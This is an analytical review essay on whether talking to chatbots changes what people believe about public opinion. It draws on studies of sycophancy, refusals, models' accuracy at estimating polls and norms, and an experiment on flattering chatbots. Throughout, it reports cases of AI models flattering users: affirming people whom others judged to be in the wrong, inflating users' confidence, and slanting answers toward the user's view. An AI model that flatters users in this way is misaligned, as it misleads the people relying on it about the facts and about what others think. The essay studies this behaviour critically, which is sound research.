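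In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 completions of the phrase "AI is like..." from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted them into 20 groups. Tools and brains each made up 10% of the answers, search engines 9% and libraries 5%. None of the groups was "the public" or "the average person". The closest was the mirror, at 4%, which included a comparison to an echo chamber that repeats what people have told it. Mirror metaphors became less common over the period.

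However, the metaphors people use for how AI works may not reveal whose views they think it expresses. Someone could compare a chatbot to a calculator and still assume that its political opinions are typical. A direct test would show people a chatbot's answer about a policy, with no mention of public opinion, and ask whose views they think the answer reflects. The options could include the developer, experts, people who write online, the general public and the user.

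### Agreement as company, refusal as taboo

Even if Anna learns nothing about the city from a chatbot that agrees with her, she may feel less alone. That could make her more willing to speak out while her estimate stays at 30%, just as one sympathetic colleague might encourage her without making her think she is in the majority.

People may increasingly see chatbots as companions. In Cheng and colleagues' data, metaphors that implied human qualities became 34% more common over the study period. Comparisons to friends, teachers and assistants all became more frequent, although comparisons to friends still made up only 2% of the total.

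Feeling supported is easy to confuse with feeling confident. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how users judge sycophantic AI, participants rated how much they agreed with a statement on a subject such as a four-day working week, and how confident they were in their opinion, before discussing the subject with a chatbot. A rise in confidence could come from feeling supported or from hearing a good argument. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants who chatted with AI became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but the chatbot had given them information as well as agreement. To isolate felt support, researchers could compare a chatbot that merely agrees with one that gives the same arguments without taking a side. They could then ask participants how alone they feel in their view and, separately, what share of the public agrees with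 them.

A refusal could have the opposite effect. If a chatbot declines to argue for a position, or adds a warning first, the user may conclude that the position is socially dangerous. Noelle-Neumann thought people constantly look for cues of this kind. But such a cue is about which opinions people punish, and a popular view can still be taboo, so the user may go quiet without changing their estimate of how many people agree. Zhao and colleagues found a loosely parallel link on Reddit between heavier moderation and self-silencing.

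Whether a user takes a refusal this way probably depends on whom they hold responsible for it. If Anna attributes it to the company's cautious lawyers, she learns about the company, but if she thinks the company is avoiding whatever would offend its customers, she may also learn something about what the public disapproves of. Users disagree about who is responsible for what chatbots do. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, 31% of participants who explained their views attributed control to the people behind the AI (its developers and users). In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), users variously blamed manipulative output on the model, its designers or themselves.

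Refusals are also inconsistent. The editorial in *Exploring Engagement With Complex Information* (2026) describes an audit by FitzGerald and colleagues of seven chatbots' responses to questions about conspiracy theories. The chatbots' safeguards varied substantially, both from one chatbot to another and from topic to topic. Someone who took one chatbot's refusal as a sign that a topic was taboo might find that another chatbot would discuss it.

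### Reasons to discount the answer

Users have good reasons to ignore a chatbot as a guide to what most people think. The most basic is that it belongs to no reference group. Anna wants to know what her colleagues or the city's residents think, and a chatbot is neither a colleague nor a resident. By contrast, a newspaper has a known readership, and a stranger on a train is a member of the public.

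A chatbot also can't ostracise Anna by excluding her from lunch or repeating her opinion to her manager, so she has little reason to conform to it for the sake of acceptance. This is a strong objection to direct normative influence but a weaker one to the other routes. A newspaper can't shun its readers either, yet it can change their view of what the people who might shun them think.

Users may also think the chatbot is biased. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants rated AI models' answers to political questions. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, although this varied by issue. A conservative who notices such a lean may think the chatbot favors liberal views. She would then have little reason to treat its answer as a sign of what the whole country thinks, though she might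 treat it as a sign of what liberals think.

Finally, users may think the chatbot is only repeating their own views. In interviews for *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices who solved problems with a chatbot's help, twelve participants described real chatbots giving inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with the user. But the study used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and most participants could not tell them apart. Many who did notice a difference attributed it to how they had worded their questions.

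People may still allow for sycophancy even when they don't detect it in a particular answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to their sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 SD closer together. A version instructed to be more sycophantic produced less convergence. The researchers suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but don't adjust fully when a chatbot flatters them more than usual. If people treat cues about the majority in the same way, ordinary sycophancy would do little to convince them that everyone agrees with them. That is a considerable extrapolation, however, because the result concerns people's own choices rather than their beliefs about what others think.

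### Does it matter who is speaking?

Experiments that change what people believe about a chatbot should show how much its identity matters. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Boissin and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to a machine and a human. Each of the 955 participants named a conspiracy theory or other doubtful idea they believed, then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against it over two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". In the expert group, 45% later described the speaker as human, while 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI.

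Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other ideas fell by about 6, whichever label participants had seen. A more conversational tone made no measurable difference. Boissin cautions that the source might still matter in other settings, such as when people distrust it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change each participant's mind over three rounds. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward sources favoured by the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,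 with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of participants who completely reversed their position dropped from 34% to 22%. Participants who saw the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

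A chatbot's perceived politics may matter more for some messages than for others. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) studied chatbots that fact-checked news headlines. It found that the chatbot's perceived political distance from participants mattered only when the headline was also politically distant from them.

Boissin and colleagues and DiGiuseppe and Robison measured people's own beliefs, so their results don't establish that a chatbot can shift a perceived majority whether or not people know it is a machine, as long as they don't think it is partisan. The speaker's identity may matter differently for beliefs about what other people think. An argument about rent control is equally sound whoever makes it, which may be why the label made no difference in the first experiment. But an opinion is evidence of what the public thinks only insofar as the speaker represents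 the public. The "expert" label is also of little help, because an expert isn't a typical member of the public either. A more useful comparison would present the same answer as the work of an AI, the opinion of one randomly chosen citizen, or a summary of a thousand citizens' opinions.

The bias warning could change users' perceptions of what most people think in opposite ways. A user who distrusts ChatGPT will probably also distrust its claims about majority opinion. But under the persuasive press inference, she could resist its arguments and still expect them to persuade other people. The warning might then reduce ChatGPT's influence on her own view while making her more convinced that public opinion was moving against it. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results are compatible with either outcome.

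### How many people is one answer worth?

A small calculation shows how much the effect of a chatbot's answer depends on what the user thinks the chatbot represents. Suppose Ben supports a policy and thinks that about half the public does too, but isn't very sure. A Beta(5,5) distribution can describe his uncertainty. It is a curve over levels of support from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50% and most of its weight between about 25% and 75%. Ben is as uncertain as if his estimate rested on ten people, five for the policy and five against.

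Ben asks a chatbot about the policy, and its answer is favourable. If he counts this as equivalent to meeting *k* randomly chosen supporters, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives his new estimate:

(5 + *k*) / (10 + *k*)

The table also shows what would happen if Ben started with the same estimate but much more certainty, as if it were based on a hundred people.

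| How Ben treats the answer | *k* | Estimate if he starts with Beta(5,5) | Estimate if he starts with Beta(50,50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An echo of his own view | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Two random people | 2 | 58% | 51% |
| Ten random people | 10 | 75% | 55% |

The same answer can therefore raise his estimate by 25 points or leave it unchanged. Someone who thinks a chatbot averages the internet might choose a *k* well above ten. The last column suggests that the effect would be smaller on familiar issues, where people already have a firm idea of what others think.

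The chatbot's agreement is no evidence of what the public thinks, because it would have backed Ben's view either way. By the same logic, Ben should take more notice if a chatbot he considers a flatterer disagrees with him. Real users may not reason so carefully. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that convergence was more strongly associated with opposing considerations than with supporting ones.

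A user can also count repeated answers from one chatbot as separate evidence. If Ben asks the same chatbot five times, gets five similar answers and counts each as two new people, his estimate will reach 75%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses a related error mathematically. In its model, a user tells a chatbot what they believe, and the chatbot replies with examples chosen to fit that belief. A user who mistakes these examples for independent evidence grows steadily more confident without learning anything new about the world.

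Under the persuasive press inference, Ben would predict how the chatbot influences other people's opinions instead of treating its answer as a sample of them. Suppose he assumes that half of all adults have received the same favourable answer, that half of those adults had opposed the policy, and that the answer converted one in ten of these opponents. He would then raise his estimate of support for the policy by 2.5 points. To reach 75% this way, he would have to believe that the answer had converted every opponent who received it.

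Researchers could also run the first calculation backwards to estimate how much weight a user gave the chatbot's answer. If a user starts with Ben's original uncertainty, and a conversation moves his estimate from 50% to 52% without changing his own attitude, he has given the chatbot's answer about 0.4 times the weight of one person's.

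## How accurately do chatbots report public opinion, and can they correct false ideas of it?

A chatbot's answer will mislead Ben about public opinion only if it is wrong, however much weight he gives it. An accurate answer could correct a false belief he already has.

A chatbot's accuracy is hard to check because its answer could describe actual public opinion, perceived public opinion, or neither. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) uses a Gallup survey in which 62% of respondents in Argentina said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Respondents guessed, on average, that about 38% of their compatriots would do the same. A chatbot asked whether Argentines would pay for climate action could estimate actual support (62%) or perceived support (38%). It could also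 reply that such payments are a good idea, which is a position on the issue rather than an estimate of public opinion. If the chatbot gave 38% as the level of actual support, it would confirm the mistake Argentines already make.

### Asking for the poll figures

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared chatbots' predictions of public opinion with polls. It used a dataset that Cen and other researchers had built by questioning models almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The prompt asked each model to predict what share of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or of Donald Trump. All nine models that gave usable figures for Harris overestimated her favourability compared with five polls from that summer and autumn. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls,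 and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well above 80%. In the polls, favourable and unfavourable opinions of her were nearly equal. Errors for Trump were smaller, about 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the model and the poll.

Internet access did not consistently improve accuracy. Several models refused to give any percentages, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but answered for Trump. Parikh and colleagues point out that the models left in the comparison may be the ones most willing to guess. The prompt also asked for a forecast, so some of the error may come from poor prediction rather than from misjudging current opinion.

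Policy questions avoid the forecasting problem. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. The model estimated how the answers would split within each of 20 groups, such as white conservative women. On average, the mean of its estimated answers differed from the group's actual mean by about 15% of the length of the answer scale, or about 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

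The model was least accurate about conservatives. Its error for very conservative groups exceeded its error for moderates by about 6.5% of the scale, compared with 1.3% for very liberal groups. A liberal who asks such a model what conservatives think therefore gets its least reliable answers. Bursztyn and Yang found that people's own guesses are also worst when they are about an out-group.

Gong and colleagues also tried an indirect method popular with researchers, in which the model answers the survey as if it were a member of the group. They asked each question 20 times, and the model often chose the same option every time, which made a divided group look unanimous. Asking directly for percentages cut the error in the mean answer by about 10% of the scale, but slightly overstated how much people disagree. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared models with a 2020 American election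 survey and also found that the models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion is within a subgroup.

The way people phrase their questions therefore matters. Suppose Anna asks a chatbot to answer "as a typical driver in my city", and it argues against the congestion charge. She would get much the same reply whether 55% or 95% of drivers opposed the charge. If she asked what percentage of drivers opposed it, the answer could at least show whether the majority was narrow or overwhelming.

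All these models are well behind the ones people use in late 2026, and a chatbot that searches the web can quote a poll instead of guessing. But it can also search badly. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That figure covers all kinds of election questions, so the error rate for poll results alone could be higher or lower.

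### Whose opinion is the default?

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models on everyday norms, such as how acceptable people find laughing at a job interview. In the study, 555 Americans rated such behaviour from 0 to 9, and the models predicted the average rating. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than any participant's ratings. In a second round, GPT-5 beat 97.8% of participants and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7%.

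The comparison favours the models, because participants were asked for their own judgement, not for a guess at the average. Someone with unusual tastes could know what other people find acceptable and still score badly. Even so, GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios, which is high.

GPT-4.5 predicted that Americans would rate reading in church at 2.7, but the real average was 6.4. Strimling and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to make the same errors, so asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first. Shared errors are also the kind that would add to pluralistic ignorance.

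Some of the same researchers then looked beyond the United States, where the models did much worse. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated differences between societies at less than half their actual size. Their estimates of which societies were stricter about a given behaviour were also poor, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

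Prompting in local languages helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the differences that surveys found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the four models for ratings without naming a society. Three models gave answers that most resembled their own descriptions of the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But these default answers were not especially close to Americans' real ratings. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how well their real ratings matched the default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. So when a chatbot makes a claim about "most people" without naming a population, it may be describing Americans, somewhat inaccurately, and a user in another country has no way of knowing that.

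### Confusing what people think with what they think others think

In the Gallup survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries, respondents underestimated their compatriots' willingness to pay for climate action by 28.7 points on average. Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether four models could predict the average guess in each country. They gave the models varying amounts of information, from the country's name alone to a full description that included its income, education, inequality and actual level of support.

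With the full description, the average error was 4.6 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 7.0 for Llama 4 Maverick, 13.2 for GPT-4o mini and 14.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude did about as well as a conventional statistical model fitted to the survey's other countries. The more revealing comparison is between prompts that gave only the country's name and prompts that also gave how many of its people were actually willing to pay.

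| Model | Average error, country name only | Average error, actual support added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 points | 5.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 14.9 points |

Powdthavee and Geiger found that GPT and Gemini gave too much weight to a true and relevant fact, which made their estimates worse. With the full description, both models' estimates of how much support people think there is were too close to actual support. Both predicted a gap of only about 15 points, roughly half the real one.

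The opposite mistake would be more worrying in ordinary conversation. A user might ask how many people would pay for climate action and get the common underestimate instead of the actual figure. This could easily happen if much of what people write about public opinion repeats their misperceptions. The experiment can't show how often it happens, because every prompt specified which number the researchers wanted.

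The models were less accurate in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet. Their accuracy ranking also changed with the subject. On 24 questions about American climate policies, Llama had the smallest average error, at 3.7 points, while GPT's average error was 17.0 points. Gemini gave no estimates, probably because of a safety filter.

Models may also make the public look more neutral than people think it is. In a study by Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, 391 British participants gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, and then judged where the general public stood. Six models tried to reproduce each participant's answers from a profile. They predicted too many neutral answers, both for participants' own views and for their judgements of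 the public. This was a side result of a study about attitude change, so it deserves less weight than the climate findings. If chatbots described public opinion to users in the same way, people on both sides of an issue would feel less outnumbered, but also less supported.

### When the answer is only the chatbot's verdict

Many chatbot answers contain no estimate of public opinion. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked leading models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which are questionnaires on political issues. They then mapped the results from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. The results show where each model falls politically, but not how many Danes share its positions.

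*AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner et al., 2025) compared several models' answers to climate questions with the People's Climate Vote 2024, a survey by the United Nations Development Programme and the University of Oxford. The models' answers did not significantly favour any demographic group, but they sometimes differed markedly from the majority view, so a user who took one of those answers as typical would be wrong about what most people believe.

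The gap is especially wide when the question is about the user's own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of these cases.

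The human comparison figure is 0% because the researchers picked only posts that the community had condemned. The result therefore shows how often models side with people whom others have judged to be wrong, not how often they contradict human judgement in general. The voters were also Reddit users, who aren't a sample of any country's public, and Cheng and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that the human responses probably reflect American norms. Within those limits, someone who took the chatbot's verdict to mean "most people would say I was fine" would have been wrong about half the time.

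The models' tone makes this mistake easier. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the models' replies rarely stated outright that the user was right, and tended to use neutral, academic language instead. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The reply described this as "unconventional" but seemingly motivated by a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Because such a reply sounds impartial, it is easy to mistake for what a reasonable majority would think.

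These verdicts may be compatible with the models' success at predicting American norms, because the two tasks are different. Strimling and colleagues asked what other people would think, while the Reddit users asked whether they had done wrong. A model may be able to predict the community's disapproval and still not mention it unless the user asks. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same 2,000 posts and asking how the community voted. If it usually answered correctly, users could avoid much of the problem by asking what other people would think.

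### How a true figure can change behaviour

Correcting a false idea of public opinion can change what people do without changing their own views on the issue. Someone who privately approves of something may avoid it because he expects others to disapprove. If he learns that most of them approve too, he has less reason to hold back.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia, where by custom a husband typically had the final say on whether his wife took a job. The men were asked whether they supported women working outside the home and how many other men like them did, with a financial incentive for the answers. The vast majority were in favour, but they substantially underestimated how many others were, even among their own neighbours.

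Bursztyn and colleagues then told a randomly chosen group of the men the true level of support. To see whether this changed more than their answers, they offered the men a service that would help their wives look for work. Because signing up was costly, it was a better sign of real willingness than a survey response. Men who had learned the true figure were more likely to sign up. Four months later, more of these men's wives had applied for outside jobs and gone to interviews. In a separate experiment with a local company, telling women the true level of support also led them to switch towards work outside the home.

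The information went to a randomly selected group of the men, so other differences between them can't explain the result. Why it had this effect is less certain. Some men may have felt freer to do what they already wanted, while others may have taken their neighbours' approval as evidence that the idea was good, which would be informational influence.

In the 11-country climate experiment, by contrast, an accurate figure barely changed people's willingness to express their view. The Saudi men faced a particular decision that their neighbours would notice and might condemn, and most of them already supported women working. People who accept climate science may have much less to fear from saying so. Helping a wife find work is also a different outcome from voicing an opinion, and the Saudi experiment doesn't show that the men talked about the subject any more than before.

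A correction also has to match the question people are wrong about. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, which largely reproduced the original finding that people underestimate support for women working. But the pattern was markedly different on three questions about how women's work affects the family. A chatbot that paraphrased the original result as "most Saudis are relaxed about working mothers" would go beyond the evidence.

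### Could a chatbot do the correcting?

A chatbot doesn't need to be very accurate to help someone who is badly wrong. On the climate question, Powdthavee and Geiger cite worldwide figures showing that 69% of people are willing to contribute, but people think that only 43% are. If a chatbot underestimates actual support by 15 points and says 54%, a user who believes it ends up closer to the truth and correctly thinks that a majority is willing. But if support for an issue is 55% and users already guess 50%, a chatbot that is 15 points too low says 40%, which triples the error of a user who believes it and makes them mistake a majority for a minority.

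Chatbots are therefore most promising where misperceptions are large, but their estimates may also be least accurate there. In the climate survey, people underestimated support by 44 points in Guinea and 42 in Afghanistan, and the models' estimates of perceived support were least accurate in poorer and less connected countries. If their estimates of actual support follow the same pattern, a chatbot would need local survey data to correct misperceptions there reliably.

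Trials in which a chatbot corrects people have mostly dealt with errors other than false ideas of public opinion. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, recruited 1,201 people worried about climate change and studied whether talking to a chatbot corrected their ideas about which actions cut emissions most. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) studied groups who judged whether statements on subjects such as inflation and immigration were true. Both studies concern facts about the world, which an argument or a piece of evidence can settle.

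An experiment by Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) comes closer. They had 1,983 American adults talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a partisan with a position on an issue, and varied whether the position was the one people would expect from that party. They hypothesised that conversations reduce polarisation most when they break the expected link between party and position. Meeting a Republican who wants stricter gun laws might change a Democrat's second-order belief by making her think that Republicans disagree among themselves more than she had supposed. But a chatbot playing a Republican isn't evidence about real ones. The change would be a correction only if real Republicans were more divided than she had thought, which she could learn more directly from a survey.

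### Designing a better answer

A chatbot that reports public opinion could give the source of its figure. It might tell Anna, for example, that 41% of 1,000 city residents supported the charge in a poll last March (an invented poll), and then quote the question. She would then know that the figure describes residents, not her colleagues, and that opinion may have changed since March. Such an answer would also keep the chatbot from substituting opinion in another place, such as the United States, without telling her. People do pick up poll figures from news stories, so there is some reason to expect that they would also take in figures from a chatbot. If no suitable poll exists, the chatbot could say so, which would be more useful than a guess and less puzzling than a refusal.

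A different proposal is to show the user several viewpoints. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue that a single authoritative voice hides how much people disagree. They sketch an interface where characters such as a Skeptic, an Optimist and a Fact Checker respond side by side, and the user can change how many there are and how diverse they are. This would make it harder to mistake one answer for everyone's opinion.

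But showing which views exist doesn't show how common they are. If 90% of residents oppose a policy and the screen shows one character on each side, a user may well conclude that the city is evenly split. Ghosh and colleagues describe three approaches distinguished in earlier research: a system can present the whole range of acceptable views, adopt a particular outlook on request, or produce answers in proportion to the views people actually hold. Only the last contains information about the size of the majority, and a user who sees a single answer still can't tell the proportions from it. A survey-based percentage beside each viewpoint would solve the problem.

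Training may work against any of these designs. Ghosh and colleagues cite a comparison in which models showed about 50% less variety in their answers after developers trained them to suit human preferences. They also cite a study in which models simulated 277 professional philosophers and produced agreement on questions that divide the real philosophers. An interface that drew several characters from such a model could display a consensus that doesn't exist.

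Companies can also address this in the published documents that set out the values, priorities and behaviour they train their models to follow, such as OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution. Ghosh and colleagues welcome the openness, but object that a small group inside one company writes a single set of values for users everywhere. Their objection applies mainly to the positions a chatbot takes, because reporting other people's opinions is more a question of accuracy. A rule that chatbots name the population and the source whenever they mention what "most people" think would be equally useful in different countries.

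## Do people change their estimates of others' views after talking to a chatbot?

Hardly anyone has measured this. Many experiments record people's own views before and after a chat with an AI. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also measured what position participants thought the AI had taken. But there seems to be no published experiment in which participants estimate, before and after a chat, what percentage of the public holds some view. Such an experiment would be easy to miss, because researchers tend to treat these estimates as a side measure. The best evidence so far is in a footnote and an appendix table of a paper by Conlon and Schwardmann on a different topic.

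### The one direct measurement

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. The 30 decision tasks included sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and pricing two bags of coffee. In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for instance toward sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then decided either without a chat, after talking to the baseline chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic version that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Each participant experienced each condition three or four times. After each final choice, participants made the paid guess about other participants.

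Without a chat, people who leaned toward a higher choice also guessed that more of the others would choose high, a correlation researchers call false consensus. Their guesses were 0.57 SD above those of people who leaned toward a lower choice. The baseline chat narrowed this gap by 0.11 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.19), and the more sycophantic chat did not change it. The table shows the change in the gap between the two groups on three measures. Negative numbers mean the groups moved closer together.

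| Measure | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own choice | −0.21 SD | −0.04 SD |
| Confidence in own leaning | −0.05 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Guess about other participants | −0.11 SD | 0.00 SD |

These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for stable differences between people and between tasks. Without the adjustment, the baseline effect on guesses about other people drops to 0.07 SD, with an interval that just includes zero, and the two chatbots no longer differ clearly. The effect on people's own choices hardly changes (0.22 SD), so the result about guesses is much less robust.

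The effect is also small. If the guesses had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is plausible for answers of this kind, the baseline chat would have narrowed a gap of about 14 points to about 11. The average guess barely moved, because one group's guesses fell while the other's rose.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the more sycophantic chatbot made participants surer of their own leaning, but they did not come to think that more people shared it. The interval rules out an effect in that direction larger than about 0.07 SD. This is evidence, at least in these tasks, against the worry that sycophancy convinces each user that everyone agrees with them. The chatbot was a strong test of that worry because it was more sycophantic than any of the 102 other models tested.

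### Learning about others, or following one's own choice?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the guesses converged because participants took the baseline chat as information about what others would choose. Some conversations did discuss other people's choices. The researchers' list of considerations includes that other players might not contribute much to a shared fund, that a partner will probably cooperate, and that many people invest in the S&P 500. But such considerations apply to only a few of the 30 tasks. The instructions also told participants that the chatbot knew nothing about a task except what they wrote to it. It could not have known what other participants had done, although users might still have thought it had a general idea of how people behave.

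The rival explanation is projection, in which the chat changes a participant's own choice, and that changes her guess about others. If the chatbot talks her into sending the stranger $1, she may guess that more of the others are generous, though she has learned nothing about them.

The published figures allow a rough check of whether projection explains the change in guesses. The baseline chat shrank the gap in choices by 19% and the gap in guesses by 20%, while the more sycophantic chat shrank neither by more than about 3%. Projection would produce this pattern, with almost nothing left to be explained by people separately learning what others think. The unadjusted figures fit less well (21% for choices and 12% for guesses), but the guesses still moved no further than projection would predict. The check assumes that a choice changed by a chat affects the guess as much as a choice the person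 would have made anyway. The intervals are also wide enough that people could have learned something about others' views.

The order of the questions also favoured projection, because participants made their own choice and said how confident they were in it before estimating what others would choose. They gave no estimate before the chat, so nobody can tell whose estimate changed.

Other explanations lie between these two. A participant who learns from the chatbot that she has misread the tax brackets may reasonably expect most people to reach the correct figure. Or she may remember that the instructions told everyone they might talk to a chatbot, and assume that it has swayed the others too. That would be the persuasive press inference applied to a chatbot.

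Comparing the 30 tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's data could help show whether projection alone explains the change in guesses. If it does, guesses should have converged only in tasks where choices converged, and roughly in proportion. If people also learned about others, guesses should have moved even in tasks where the chat didn't change choices. The estimates for single tasks are noisy, so the comparison would be suggestive but not conclusive.

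Another analysis would compare conversations in which the chatbot mentioned other people with those in which it didn't, using the researchers' existing codes. But users often raise the subject themselves, so any difference could reflect opinions they already held. One participant, for example, told the more sycophantic chatbot that people had been "less than generous about sharing" in a similar decision. The chatbot replied that this experience was a valuable guide, and the participant contributed nothing to the shared fund.

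Comparing the guesses of people who made the same choice with and without a chat would be misleading, because the chat changes who makes each choice. Someone who sends $1.50 because a chatbot talked her up from 50 cents differs from someone who would have sent $1.50 anyway, and may have thought differently about others even before the chat. Checking whether the guesses became more accurate wouldn't help much either. Both groups are guessing the same true figure, so anything that brings their guesses closer together will tend to reduce their errors, whatever the cause.

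To separate the explanations properly, an experimenter has to control what the chatbot says about other people.

### Why flattery might cancel out

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a small mathematical model of how a flattering chatbot could bring people together. Two users disagree about the best decision, and Δμ is the distance between their starting views. The chatbot has some evidence of its own, but it shades its report toward each user's leaning by an amount β. Users are familiar with flattery and subtract the amount they expect, β̄. They then average what is left with their starting view, giving the chatbot's report a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The distance between them changes by

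*w* × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

Say one user would send the stranger $1 and the other $2, and both give the chatbot a weight of 20%. If it flatters them exactly as much as they expect, the first term is zero and the gap shrinks by 20 cents. If it shifts its report toward each user's view by 25 cents more than they expect, the gap shrinks by only 10 cents. At 50 cents more than expected, the gap stays the same, and beyond that the users move apart. In this model, flattery does harm only when it exceeds what users expect.

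The model fits the weaker convergence after the more sycophantic chat. It also predicts that people who underestimate flattery will converge less, and participants who used AI less than weekly did converge less in their choices (0.10 SD, against 0.26 SD for weekly users). But weekly users also found the conversations more useful, so a simpler explanation may be that they gave the chatbot more weight.

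The model is about the best decision, but the same algebra works if the unknown is the share of the public that supports a policy. Supporters and opponents would then move closer together in their estimates if they thought the chatbot had real evidence about public opinion. A user who thought it had none would set *w* to zero and keep her estimate.

All this depends on users noticing the flattery. The 557 participants in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* had little chance to notice it. They tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 while a chatbot supplied further sequences. The rule was that all the numbers were even. When the sequences came at random from a prepared list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with an unmodified GPT-5.1, which inflated participants' confidence about as much as a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic.

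Cues about majority opinion may be more like those number sequences than like advice about a gift. When a chatbot argues for what a user already wants to do, she can see that it is taking her side. But a remark like "many people feel the way you do" looks like a plain fact. She may not ask whether the chatbot would have told someone who disagrees with her the same thing, and so may discount the remark less than she would an argument. No experiment has tested this.

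### How far economic choices resemble public opinion

The "others" in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were fellow participants making private decisions. One decision was how much cola to order in a business game, and nobody would think worse of a participant for ordering too much. Most of the tasks don't divide people into parties or camps, and people have never seen a poll about them. On a contested issue, by contrast, people already have some idea of what the country thinks and often have a stake in being on the popular side.

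It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Participants had little to go on when guessing about strangers in an unfamiliar game, so a short chat should have moved their guesses more easily than it would move a firm impression of public opinion. But a chat about immigration is far more likely than one about coffee to include mentions of what people think, and those mentions might be what changes users' estimates.

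A few tasks come closer to politics. In one, participants rated a bill that would raise every household's income by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. But the description presented the bill as a joint effort by Democrats and Republicans, which removed the most obvious clue to who would support it. The published result for guesses pools all 30 tasks, so it doesn't show the effect for this bill alone. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved.

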